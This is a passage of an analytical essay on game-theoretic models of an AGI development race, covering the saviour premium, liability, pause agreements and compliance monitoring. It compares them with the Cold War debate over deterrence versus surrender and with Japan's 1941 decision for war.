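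Polborn also finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two rivals when the gain from winning is no greater than the loss from catastrophe. In the first example, the risk falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five, because a player who loosens restrictions slightly is less likely to beat all the others. Adding rivals tends to raise the risk in most of the models in the previous section, including the later one that Polborn wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda.

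### The saviour premium

Holding back can also make things worse if the rival is more careless. Tan adds this belief to the model by giving the two players different chances of alignment. The ruin terms then no longer cancel completely, leaving D multiplied by the difference between one's own chance of alignment and the rival's, which Tan calls the "saviour premium".

A worse catastrophe gives a player more reason to race if it thinks it is more likely than its rival to align AGI. Suppose a player in the earlier example puts its own chance at 50% and the rival's at 40%. If ruin means a loss of 100, the premium is 10, which covers the whole investment, so the player will deploy for any prize above zero. If ruin means a loss of 1,000, the premium is 100, and the player would deploy even if aligned AGI were worth nothing to it.

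By contrast, a worse catastrophe deters a player who thinks the rival is safer. If the player puts the rival's chance at 60%, the smallest prize at which it deploys rises from 40 to 220 as the loss from ruin rises from 100 to 1,000. But there may be few such players. When each player believes it is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, and both still speed up.

The calculation also assumes that the rival is about to deploy. In the example, the supposed saviour's AI has a 50% chance of ruining everyone, so deploying it reduces the danger only if the alternative is the rival's AI, which has a 60% chance. If the rival could be persuaded to wait, the premium would give no reason to hurry.

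### Whether waiting has value

In ordinary investment theory, a firm facing a risky, irreversible decision often does well to wait and learn more. Tan argues that waiting loses this value in a race to AGI, because the player who waits suffers the same ruin if the rival's AI fails. This argument is hard to accept given Tan's own assumptions about safety. In the model, the chance of alignment is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning. That chance rises from zero toward certainty as τ grows, so every delay makes the technology safer.

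The deployment threshold leaves this benefit out because it compares being first with being second at a single moment. Suppose five years of research have raised the chance of alignment to 50%, and five more at the same rate would raise it to 75%. If the prize is worth 60 and ruin is worth −100, deploying now has an expected value of −30. If both players wait five years and each then has an even chance of being first, the expected value is −7.5. If one player waits but the rival deploys immediately, the expected value for the player who waits is −50.

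Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance of such a preemptive move is below 53%. If the loss from ruin is 1,000, the threshold rises to 93%. This simple comparison leaves out impatience and any growth in the prize, but it shows that waiting is worthless only if the rival is almost certain to move, and that a worse catastrophe can be a reason to wait even in Tan's setting.

Fudenberg and Koh include the benefit of waiting from the start. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate, and the hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed it. In the equilibrium with restraint, the leading firm advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. It pauses even though the rival is racing, because a follower adds no danger until it draws level. The leader's existing capabilities remain hazardous until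 safety catches up.

This kind of restraint is easier to sustain when firms are more patient or safety improves faster. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. Safety research helps less when each firm expects the other to race.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by the leader, using illustrative numbers. The follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader pauses, that source gradually runs out, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, and to 27% if both pause for the same period.

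Nearly all of the benefit comes from the leader's restraint, which is the opposite of what the argument for racing assumes. This result depends on Gan's strong assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's project, perhaps by intervening against it. Under that assumption, a mutual pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%. If the follower instead completes its project, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present the percentages as estimates of the real risk.

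### Liability and prize-sharing

A shared loss cancels out of the deployment decision, so Tan proposes a loss that falls only on the player who deploys. A private liability for unsafe deployment changes the threshold to (I + (1 − π) × liability)/((1 − 2S)π). In the example with ruin at 100, a liability of 20 doubles the threshold from 20 to 40.

Tan sets a higher target because each player ignores the ruin that the other would suffer. Even a player who refused to deploy at a loss would therefore deploy too early for the two players' combined good. Their combined gain is positive only if the prize exceeds 220, and a liability of 200, twice one player's loss from ruin, raises the deployment threshold to 220. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the losses from a global catastrophe, and sees the rule as a practical guide only for disasters that civilization would survive.

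No court would be left to collect the liability after an extinction, so Tan suggests a deposit that the developer would forfeit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. The formula, by contrast, charges the liability only if the AI turns out to be misaligned. A deposit that the developer lost even if the AI was aligned would need to be only 100 in the example. Both versions require an authority that can hold the developer's money, and two rival states have no such authority above them.

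Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. Giving the second player about 45% of it also raises the threshold to 220. If the loss from ruin is 1,000, the required share is 49.5%, and with an equal split nobody has a reason to be first. Donations under a windfall clause would work the same way, and run into the same difficulty when the prize is military power. Tan regards the two remedies as complementary, because a player who fears losing all control over its future may accept even a large fine in order to win.

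Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race by itself. It would raise estimates of how bad ruin would be, but that doesn't change the deployment threshold, and players who think they are safer than their rivals would speed up. This prediction seems too strong, because an accident would probably also lower estimates of the chance of alignment, which does affect the threshold. If that estimate fell from 50% to 10%, players in the example would wait for a prize of 100 instead of 20, because they would be less likely to collect it.

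### Catching a rival who cheats

A mutual pause is easier to keep if each side can detect and respond to a violation. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. The countries can agree that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. A country that cheats then gains an advantage for only one round but makes the dangerous race permanent. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the countries earn the same returns in the meantime at either pace, the shared loss needed to keep the pause stable falls from 16 to 1.6. This result depends on each country detecting the other's acceleration by the next round.

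Repeated play does not help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China both choose sabotage. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

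Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with built-in processors that could prove how owners use the chips. They set the value of a continuing agreement at 1, victory at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If an unrestricted race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is 1.5 × 0.9 × the cheating state's chance of winning. Cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if that chance is above 74%, which they think quick detection would make very unlikely.

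They concede that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the chance of winning needed to justify cheating would fall to 61%, making cheating more tempting. Fear of defeat supports the agreement here because a state that cheats may lose the race it starts.

Gan also works out how much monitoring an agreement needs. In the main example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1, so a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project begun later would catch up sooner. The time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The countries therefore need ever closer monitoring, which after about 19 months costs more than the agreement is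 worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Countries that are more evenly matched have even less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

That example assumes only a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race. When Gan uses the 80% risk from the simulated race instead, the agreement initially fails for a different reason. Even after catching the follower cheating, the leader would rather stay paused than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough that the leader's threat to restart it becomes credible. At the original cost of monitoring, the countries can then sustain the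 agreement only until a little after the tenth month.

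## The Cold War debate over surrender and nuclear war

The rational choice in the game models often depends on how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. Philosophers argued over that comparison during the Cold War, when defeat for the West meant domination by the Soviet Union and catastrophe meant nuclear war. Keeping nuclear weapons to deter the Soviets made domination unlikely but carried some risk of war. Giving them up while the Soviets kept theirs would have made domination more likely but full-scale war perhaps less likely. The philosophers asked whether it is rational to accept a small chance of annihilation to avoid a larger chance of domination.

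### Russell and Hook

In 1958 Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner for nuclear disarmament, debated Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and fierce critic of communism, in the American magazine *The New Leader*. In a note listed in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 77838* (2004), Russell recalled the subject as whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory. Both men soon restated their positions, Russell in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) and Hook in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a magazine symposium.

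Russell argued that the slogan "liberty or death", made famous by the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, did not fit nuclear war. Henry's death might have helped to win liberty for others, but deaths in a nuclear war would not. Such a war could end the human species or leave a few bands of plunderers, and the best outcome he could imagine was despotic governments rationing the necessities of life. Even if communism was as bad as its worst enemies claimed, later generations could improve it, as people had in time reformed or swept away past tyrannies, whereas nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses".

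Russell also thought the chance of annihilation would grow over time, because an accidental war was improbable in any given month but almost certain over a long cold war. American warning stations had mistaken flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and bombers had set off before anyone discovered the error.

Hook called the choice between war and surrender absurd. He believed the communists would start only a war they expected to win easily, so the West could prevent war by staying ready to fight one. If the West promised to disarm regardless of what the Soviets did, the Soviets would have no reason to accept controls on their own weapons. Even surrender might not bring safety, because communist China might one day fight the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons and leave Westerners "both Red and Dead". Hook also thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would destroy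 all life.

Hook's moral argument was that survival does not justify everything. He wrote that right and wrong still apply when nobody expects to survive, just as the passengers of a sinking ship may not do whatever they like in the rush for the lifeboats. He asked why anyone should have died resisting Hitler if later generations would accept a similar tyranny to stay alive. The writer David Bazelon (1963) recalled being frightened by one of Hook's arguments against Russell, that without a nuclear threat to deter them, the Russians could demand that the West hand over any individual, even Hook. After thinking it over, Bazelon offered to go in his place if Hook was still unwilling.

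The political theorist Hannah Arendt had already identified a weakness in the comparison with resisting Hitler. According to *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, in the journal Worldview, she observed that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race. The philosopher McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, explains why making that choice for oneself doesn't justify making it for everyone. People may be willing to die for their country only because they expect others to live on. He adds that domination would still let those who preferred death choose it, whereas a nuclear war would kill people who preferred to live.

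Hook's claim that readiness prevents war is harder to dismiss. If it is true, keeping the weapons makes both nuclear war and domination unlikely, so the West has little reason to surrender. But his argument covers only planned wars. Russell feared an accidental war, and keeping bombers ready to leave at the first alarm makes such a war more likely.

Hook also reminded readers that Russell had once urged the West to threaten the Kremlin with atomic weapons. According to Perkins (1994), Russell had hoped in the early postwar years that such a threat would make the Soviets accept world government or international control of atomic energy. His change of mind was not necessarily inconsistent, because a war fought while only the United States had the bomb could hardly have led to the mutual annihilation he later feared.

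### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

Russell's note describes a comparison between two outcomes, but governments choose policies, which only change how likely each outcome is. In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), the philosopher Gregory Kavka presented the decision as a choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war, the graver disaster, and a greater risk of domination, the lesser one. He argued that neither maximizing expected value nor maximin, the familiar rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, was well suited to such a choice. He proposed instead the disaster avoidance principle, which favors the option that makes it least likely that any disaster will happen.

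The three rules can each lead to a different policy. The table below adds minimal deterrence, a policy McMahan discusses, which means keeping only the smallest arsenal that would reliably deter a nuclear attack. The probabilities are invented. War has a value of −100, domination −20 and avoiding both 0.

| Policy | War | Domination | Either disaster | Worst case | Expected value | Rule that selects it |
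|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deterrence | 10% | 2% | 12% | −100 | −10.4 | Disaster avoidance |
| Minimal deterrence | 4% | 12% | 16% | −100 | −6.4 | Expected value |
| Unilateral disarmament | 0% | 40% | 40% | −20 | −8 | Maximin |

Maximin favors disarmament because it is the only one of the three policies with no chance of war. This would be true even if disarming made domination certain and deterrence carried only a one-in-a-million chance of war. But if disarmament left even the slightest chance of war, all three policies would have the same worst case and maximin would rank them equally. The possibility Hook warned about, a later war between communist powers, would be enough to produce this tie.

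With these probabilities, full deterrence has the best expected value if war is less than about 1.7 times as bad as domination, minimal deterrence does if war is between 1.7 and 7 times as bad, and disarmament does if the ratio is higher. Kavka thought that nobody had reliable figures for either the probabilities or the values. His own principle can be applied without knowing how much worse war is, and he concluded that it made deterrence permissible even for a utilitarian, who judges policies by their consequences for everyone.

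### When the principle applies

Kavka limited his principle to what he called "two-dimensional uncertainty", in which the chooser has no reliable numbers for the probabilities or the values but can confidently rank them. A chooser who has good numbers doesn't need a rule that ignores them.

Kavka assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. McMahan objects that this is not enough, because each policy could lead to either disaster. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and a 5% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1% chance of war and a 12% chance of domination. Kavka's assumption holds, but the total chance of disaster is 15% with deterrence and 13% with disarmament.

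Rankings alone are enough to show which policy makes disaster less likely only if war after disarmament is also at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubts this assumption because he thinks a full-scale war against a disarmed country is very unlikely, and because supporters of deterrence themselves warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let the Soviets coerce the United States. His objection matters most when the two policies carry similar risks of disaster. In the table, domination after disarmament is so much more likely than war under deterrence that even a rough estimate of the gap would show which policy makes disaster less likely.

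Kavka also conceded that his principle loses its force if war under deterrence is highly probable. If disaster will probably happen anyway, it makes more sense to aim for the lesser one. The principle therefore doesn't defend the leaders in the strict form of the puzzle, who race while thinking catastrophe more likely than not, though it might defend someone who accepts a modest risk of annihilation.

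Whether a risk counts as modest also depends on the period. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes a 26% chance over 30 years, and a 3% chance becomes 60%. Kavka thought the probability was low, but McMahan thought it was significant even within about 30 years, citing false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and new missiles that gave each side a reason to strike first. No nuclear war occurred in the next 30 years, but that is weak evidence for Kavka's view, since avoiding nuclear war was the more likely outcome even at a 26% risk.

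McMahan proposes a different rule, under which a policy that makes the much worse disaster less likely is better unless it makes the lesser disaster more likely by a significantly larger amount. In the table, disarmament fails this test because it lowers the chance of war by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of domination by 38. McMahan's case for disarmament therefore depends on the Soviets finding it hard to exploit. He argues that an attempt at nuclear blackmail would probably cause the United States and other countries to build weapons, and that the Soviets could not control a large and hostile American population. These are reasons to expect the chance of domination to rise by less than 38 points, but McMahan admits that the size of the increase is speculative.

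### How much worse is annihilation?

Another philosopher, Douglas Lackey, also argued from utilitarianism but rejected Kavka's conclusion. He estimated that deterrence would be justified only if it made nuclear war fifteen times less likely than unilateral disarmament would. He did not believe it did, so he concluded that deterrence was wrong on utilitarian grounds. The threshold of fifteen makes sense if a war between two nuclear powers would do about fifteen times as much harm as a nuclear attack on a country that could not retaliate.

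Lackey's argument shows that it isn't enough to know which policy makes disaster less likely, because a small probability of a far worse disaster can outweigh a large probability of a lesser one. But if deterrence made war twenty times less likely, Lackey's own threshold would favor it. He also needs at least a rough idea of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is more than Kavka thought anyone had.

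His point does limit Kavka's principle, which makes sense only if the two disasters are reasonably close in badness. If full deterrence and disarmament were the only choices in the table, deterrence would have the higher expected value only if war were less than 3.8 times as bad as domination. Someone who doesn't know the exact ratio can still follow Kavka if it is clearly below 3.8, but has good reason not to if they think war could be a hundred times as bad.

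### Whether domination can be undone

One reason to think the ratio is high is that people can outlast or overthrow a tyranny, while extinction is permanent. This was Russell's main reason for preferring defeat, and the physicist Arthur Compton had similarly said that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind. A tyranny with a 2% chance of ending each year would last 50 years on average, which is long enough to ruin many lives but short compared with the future that extinction would remove.

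Hook denied that people could overthrow a communist world government so easily. Resistance movements under Hitler had drawn hope from countries that were still free or fighting him. A dictatorship with the world's only nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. People would then obey for the same reason the West had disarmed, because resistance could only get innocent people killed.

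The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 and of the Soviet Union in 1991 only partly supports Russell. These governments fell while powerful democracies existed outside their control, and Hook had hoped that the example of free societies would encourage people in the communist world to win their own freedom. Under a single world government, there would be no free societies outside it to set that example. Its yearly chance of falling might be far below 2%, and the case for accepting defeat weakens as that chance approaches zero.

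Nuclear war might not be irreversible either. McMahan wrote in 1983 that most scientists thought it unlikely to cause extinction, though before publication he added a note that the theory of nuclear winter had raised the estimated risk. If one nuclear war in ten would end the species, the table's 10% chance of war under full deterrence implies a 1% chance of extinction. The other nine wars would still kill enormous numbers of people and would probably leave authoritarian governments in charge, so fighting one would not preserve the freedom that deterrence is meant to protect.

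Policies also differ in how easily they can be reversed. McMahan suggests minimal deterrence as a first step because the Soviet response would show how the Soviets might react to complete disarmament. If they exploited the West's smaller arsenal, the West would still have weapons and could reverse the policy. Kavka's principle is a rule for choosing with little knowledge, but it doesn't account for whether one choice would help people learn more.

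### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and McMahan thinks this makes nuclear war far worse than domination. He quotes the journalist David Watt, who thought future generations posed no special problem because if the risks of deterrence are worth taking for ourselves, they are worth taking for our descendants. One can even argue that concern for future people favors deterrence, because people who are never born lose nothing, while those born under Soviet rule would have to live with it.

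McMahan's reply uses an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change which couples met and when they had children, so that eventually everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off. The case for preventing it must therefore rest on the impersonal judgment that a future without domination would be better, rather than on the interests of these people. By that standard, McMahan thinks it surely matters more that people exist at all than that domination is prevented.

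He also argues directly that creating good lives has moral value. Most people agree that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be so miserable that it would be worse than nothing, and the best explanation is that it would harm that person. If coming into existence can harm someone, it can also benefit someone whose life is good. Since we have a moral reason to benefit people, we have a moral reason to make sure that future generations exist.

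By this reasoning, if every good life improves the world, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. McMahan tries to avoid it by treating the quality and the number of lives as separate values, so that once quality falls below a certain level, no increase in numbers can make up for a further decline. He admits that this is only a crude sketch. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, distrusts any attempt to add up the interests of centuries of unknown people.

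One can accept part of McMahan's case without adding them up precisely. Even a modest concern for whether humanity continues makes extinction much worse than a tyranny that might end. Kavka's principle is then a poor guide unless the chance of extinction is tiny or domination would be almost permanent.

But concern for the future supports disarmament only if disarming makes extinction less likely. Nelson (2024) examines the same problem for disarmament by all countries together and finds that, even if a nuclear catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, the case for disarming still depends on whether the risks of reaching and maintaining a disarmed world are low enough.

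## Japan's decision for war in 1941

Russell and Hook disagreed over whether submission to an enemy is better than ruin. Japan's leaders faced a version of that choice in 1941, when they could accept American terms or fight a country with about ten times their industrial capacity. Most of them doubted that Japan could win, but they chose to fight. This is probably the best-documented case of leaders taking a gamble they expected to lose, because they kept records of their meetings. Ike (1967) translated these records into English in *Japan's Decision for War*.

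This case concerns a war, not a technology, and Japan's leaders risked ruining their own country rather than all sides. But they reasoned much as racers do. They thought that conflict was coming whatever they did, that submission would be almost as bad as ruin, and that delay would only help their rival.

### From the embargo to Pearl Harbor

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 its troops occupied southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and the United States responded by freezing Japanese assets. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, explains that the freeze went further than President Franklin Roosevelt intended. He wanted to keep some oil flowing because he thought a complete cut-off would push Japan into attacking the Indies. But State and Treasury Department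 officials rejected every Japanese application to buy oil, and when Roosevelt found out, he let the embargo stand.

Japan imported 90% of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States, and had enough in stock for 18 to 24 months of normal use. Dean Acheson, one of the officials behind the embargo, believed that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster for Japan. Many leaders in Tokyo feared that outcome but still chose to attack.

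Ministers and the chiefs of staff debated policy in liaison conferences, then sought approval for it at an imperial conference, where the Emperor rarely spoke. On 5 September, the day before an imperial conference, Emperor Hirohito asked the army chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, how long a war would last. Sugiyama said that operations in the South Pacific would take about three months. According to the *Memoirs of Prince Konoye*, by the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye (or Konoe), the Emperor reminded Sugiyama of his earlier promise to settle the war in China in a month. Sugiyama hung his head when the Emperor said that if China was extensive, the Pacific was boundless.

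The conference of 6 September nevertheless set a deadline. If diplomacy had no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" (*Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, translation held by the University of Virginia Law Library). The talks stalled over the American demand that Japan withdraw its troops from China. Konoye wanted to make some concessions, but the war minister, Hideki Tojo, opposed this. Konoye resigned on 16 October, and Tojo succeeded him.

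On 5 November another imperial conference moved the deadline to the end of that month. Tojo warned that in two years Japan would have no oil for military use, and would become a "third-class nation" if it just sat tight. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, sent a note in which he called for Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. The imperial conference of 1 December decided on war, and six days later the navy attacked Pearl Harbor.

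### What the leaders knew about the odds

The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, pressed for an early war, but his forecast was bleak. In his statement to the 6 September conference, the *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*, he said that Japan would probably win a decisive sea battle if the Americans offered one, but that this would not end the war. He thought the Americans would most likely switch to a long war and rely on their industry. He said Japan most wanted to avoid a long war, and that it could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight. He planned to seize the resources of Southeast Asia quickly and hold them. After that, the outcome would depend on Japan's total strength and on events in the rest of the world.

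Nagano had told the Emperor the day before that Japan was like a patient who would slowly decline without an operation. The operation might be extremely dangerous, he said, but it offered some hope. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a history blog article, reports that he gave it a 30% chance of success. Konoye, who was in the room, recorded no figure, so the number is doubtful.

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, opposed the war. As Record recounts, Yamamoto told Konoye in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence in a second or third year. About two months before the attack, he wrote that Japan must not start a war "with so little chance of success". In October, Nagano told a staff conference that Yamamoto opposed the war, according to Friar Musings' *October 1941* (2026). At the same meeting, Admiral Fukudome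 predicted that Japan would have no merchant shipping capacity left by the third year of a war.

Two studies had given the government similar warnings. In August 1941 a mock cabinet of young officials and officers at the government's Total War Research Institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. The army had also commissioned a group of economists under Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru to study the economic strength of the warring powers. The group found that Britain and the United States together could far outproduce Japan, though it identified Britain's dependence on shipping as a weakness. In a 2018 book on the Akimaru group, the economic historian Kuniaki Makino argues that informed people in Japan already knew how large the economic gap was, so the army had no secret to suppress.

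The leaders still had an idea of how the war might end well. A paper prepared for the 6 September conference called it "well-nigh impossible" to expect an American surrender, but suggested that American opinion might turn if Japan won quickly in the south or if Britain fell. Many officers also thought Americans were too comfortable and divided to endure heavy losses. Nagano expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union by the end of 1941, but the Soviet counter-offensive outside Moscow began two days before Pearl Harbor.

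Japan's leaders thought that a long war was likely and that Japan could not win one by its own strength, but they did not think defeat was certain, because the Americans might lose heart or the Germans might win. It would have been strange for leaders who believed this to be confident of victory, and their private discussions show little sign that they were.

### The dead of the China war

Tojo's main argument against withdrawing from China was that Japan had already sacrificed too much in the war there. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, an article in a Japanese naval staff college journal, quotes his speech to the 5 November conference. Tojo said that Japan had sent a million men. He listed more than 100,000 dead and their bereaved families, the wounded, four years of hardship and tens of billions of yen, and concluded that Japan had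 to make all this bear fruit.

These were sunk costs, and a war with the United States could only add to the dead. Konoye, who had been prime minister when the fighting in China began, drew the opposite lesson from the same four years. He told Tojo that because of his "very great responsibility" for that war, he could not agree to enter another great war whose future he could not foresee.

Four years of fighting had not put Japan in a better position to win the next war, either. Record notes that only 11 of the army's 51 divisions were available for Southeast Asia, because the rest were committed elsewhere, mostly in China and Manchuria. Military spending had risen from 11% of government expenditure in 1936 to almost 40% in 1940.

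Kobayashi describes how Japan's commitment in China grew. The army seized Manchuria in 1931 to obtain raw materials and a barrier against the Soviet Union. Manchuria yielded less iron, coal and oil than the army had hoped, so in 1935 officers began trying to bring northern China under Japanese control. Chinese resistance became a reason for a larger war in 1937. In 1938 the General Staff planned to begin reducing its forces if it could not settle the war by the end of 1940, but commanders in the field objected and the General Staff gave way. This is escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course because they have already put in so much. Experimenters have since produced it in the laboratory.

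Tojo also made an argument that did not depend on the past. He told Konoye that if Japan yielded, the United States would become more and more high-handed and would probably not stop. A rational leader would have to take this prediction about a rival seriously. It made withdrawal look much worse, because it implied that one concession would lead to many more.

### A rational choice between bad options

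The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the usual talk of Japanese irrationality is highly misleading. As Record reports his argument, a decision is rational if people consciously try to get the most of what they value and their values are consistent. Japan's leaders met that standard, since they held dozens of conferences and debated at length which of what Sagan calls "two repugnant alternatives" to choose. Record adds that they were right that, if war was coming anyway, it was better to fight it in 1941 than later. Japan's fleet had 70% of the tonnage of the American fleet in late 1941, and the Japanese correctly projected that this would fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

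Leaders who expect to lose a war can rationally choose it only if they regard giving in as almost as bad as losing. Suppose keeping both the empire and access to oil has a value of 0, and losing a war has a value of −100. If Japan has a 30% chance of success, war has an expected value of −70, so it is the better choice only if withdrawal is worse than −70. If the chance is 10%, withdrawal has to be worse than −90. Kobayashi doubts that Japan's leaders could have had good reason to consider withdrawal that bad. A defeated Japan would have to leave China too, and would also suffer the death and destruction of the war.

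The argument about timing depends on war being inevitable, which Japan's leaders came to assume with little scrutiny. Roosevelt was preoccupied with Germany and did not want a war in the Pacific. Record points out that he might have struggled to persuade Congress to fight for British and Dutch colonies, since in August the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote. Japan might have taken the oil of the Indies without attacking American territory. This would have been risky, because American forces in the Philippines lay beside the route south, and in early December Roosevelt promised the British that he would support them. But by striking first, Japan made a probable war certain and united the United States against it.

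Japan might also have lived with the embargo. Konoye writes that he asked the government's Planning Board whether the country could make the oil it needed. The board reported that investing two billion yen in synthetic oil would yield 530,000 tons by the end of 1943 and four million tons by the end of 1944. Conquering the Dutch East Indies would bring in at most 300,000 tons in the first year and 1.5 million in the second, because the defenders would wreck the wells and Japan would have to ship the oil home.

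The synthetic figures look optimistic, as they assume almost eightfold growth in one year. Tojo looked into the question as prime minister and decided that Japan would gradually weaken without war. Konoye also had an interest in appearing prudent, but his account is not simply hindsight, because he wrote it between October 1941 and March 1942, before Japan had begun to lose. Konoye told Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the Planning Board, that it was foolish to start such a war for oil. Suzuki agreed, and added that going to war was a matter of domestic politics.

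### A sure loss or a gamble

A different explanation, based on prospect theory, is that the leaders' judgment of the options was distorted. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose under risk. In one of their problems, people chose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92% preferred it.

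According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation. The further they fall below that point, the less each additional loss hurts. If losing 4,000 feels only 1.2 times as bad as losing 3,000, then an 80% chance of losing 4,000 feels 0.96 times as bad as losing 3,000 for certain, so people prefer the gamble. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, so a 20% chance of losing nothing looks larger than it is. When the same kind of choice involves gains, most people choose the sure gain.

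Makino applies this to the Japanese leaders. They expected a slow and certain decline if they did nothing. War would probably end in something worse, but it offered a small chance of escaping loss altogether. Kobayashi instead compares war with full withdrawal from China and concentrates on the army, whose refusal to withdraw ruled out a compromise. The army measured its losses against the position it had won in China and the self-sufficient empire it hoped to build. Resentment made the loss feel greater. The United States had barred Japanese immigrants in 1924, and many officers believed the Americans would never treat Japan as an equal.

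Nagano's patient analogy fits the theory well. In an experiment Kobayashi describes, far more people chose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die, though the two statements mean the same thing. Nagano presented the war as a chance to save a dying man, but he could have described it just as accurately as a dangerous operation on a patient who had another treatment available.

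But the theory alone can't explain a gamble as bad as this one. In the 1979 problem, the larger loss is only a third bigger than the smaller one. If a lost war was three times as bad as withdrawal and Japan had an 80% chance of losing, war would attract only someone who felt that defeat was less than 1.25 times as bad as withdrawal. Kobayashi similarly criticizes an earlier study by Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte for showing that the leaders saw compromise as a loss but not why the loss seemed so enormous. Kobayashi attributes this to the army's decades of investment and resentment, which is persuasive as history but depends mostly on that history rather than on the theory.

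Kobayashi also acknowledges that prospect theory does not explain how people come to frame a choice. Anyone who already knows that Japan went to war can pick a reference point that makes war look attractive. Konoye tried to change the frame by urging Tojo to see withdrawal as a temporary step back that would let Japan recover its strength, and to accept the form of the American demand while keeping most of the substance. Tojo replied that this would damage the army's fighting spirit.

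### Army, navy and the leaders' own fate

Suzuki's remark about domestic politics suggests a third explanation, that the choice looked different from the standpoint of the army and navy than from that of Japan as a whole. Konoye called a meeting at his home on 12 October to decide between war and peace. Beforehand, a senior naval official told the cabinet secretary that the navy wanted to avoid war but could not say so openly. At the meeting the navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, left the decision to Konoye. JACAR, the Japanese archive that holds the army's record of the discussion, also describes Oikawa as giving no clear opinion, while Tojo insisted that the negotiations would fail.

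Two days later the head of the army's Military Affairs Bureau told the cabinet secretary that if the navy said openly that it did not want war, the army could control its own officers. Tojo sent Konoye a message that night saying that he too would have to reconsider. The navy replied that it could not say so formally. It had built its fleet to fight the United States, and admitting that it could not do so would have weakened its claim to money and steel. The army regarded the United States as the navy's problem, and Record notes that the army had never drawn up a plan for such a war.

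The situation partly resembled a stag hunt. Each service might have accepted peace if the other had backed down too, but neither would go first and take the blame. Tojo's offer may not have been sincere, because he had rejected any concession on troops in China that morning and may have wanted the navy to bear the responsibility, but the navy never tested it. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of historian Eri Hotta's book on the decision, reports her observation that the complicated system left nobody feeling responsible for starting the war.

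The leaders' own fate may also have mattered. A leader who expects to fall from power after any defeat has a reason to gamble for resurrection, because a greater defeat is no worse for that leader. If withdrawal and a lost war are both worth −100 to such a leader and victory is worth 0, a war with a 10% chance of success is worth −90, so the leader prefers war regardless of how many people it would kill.

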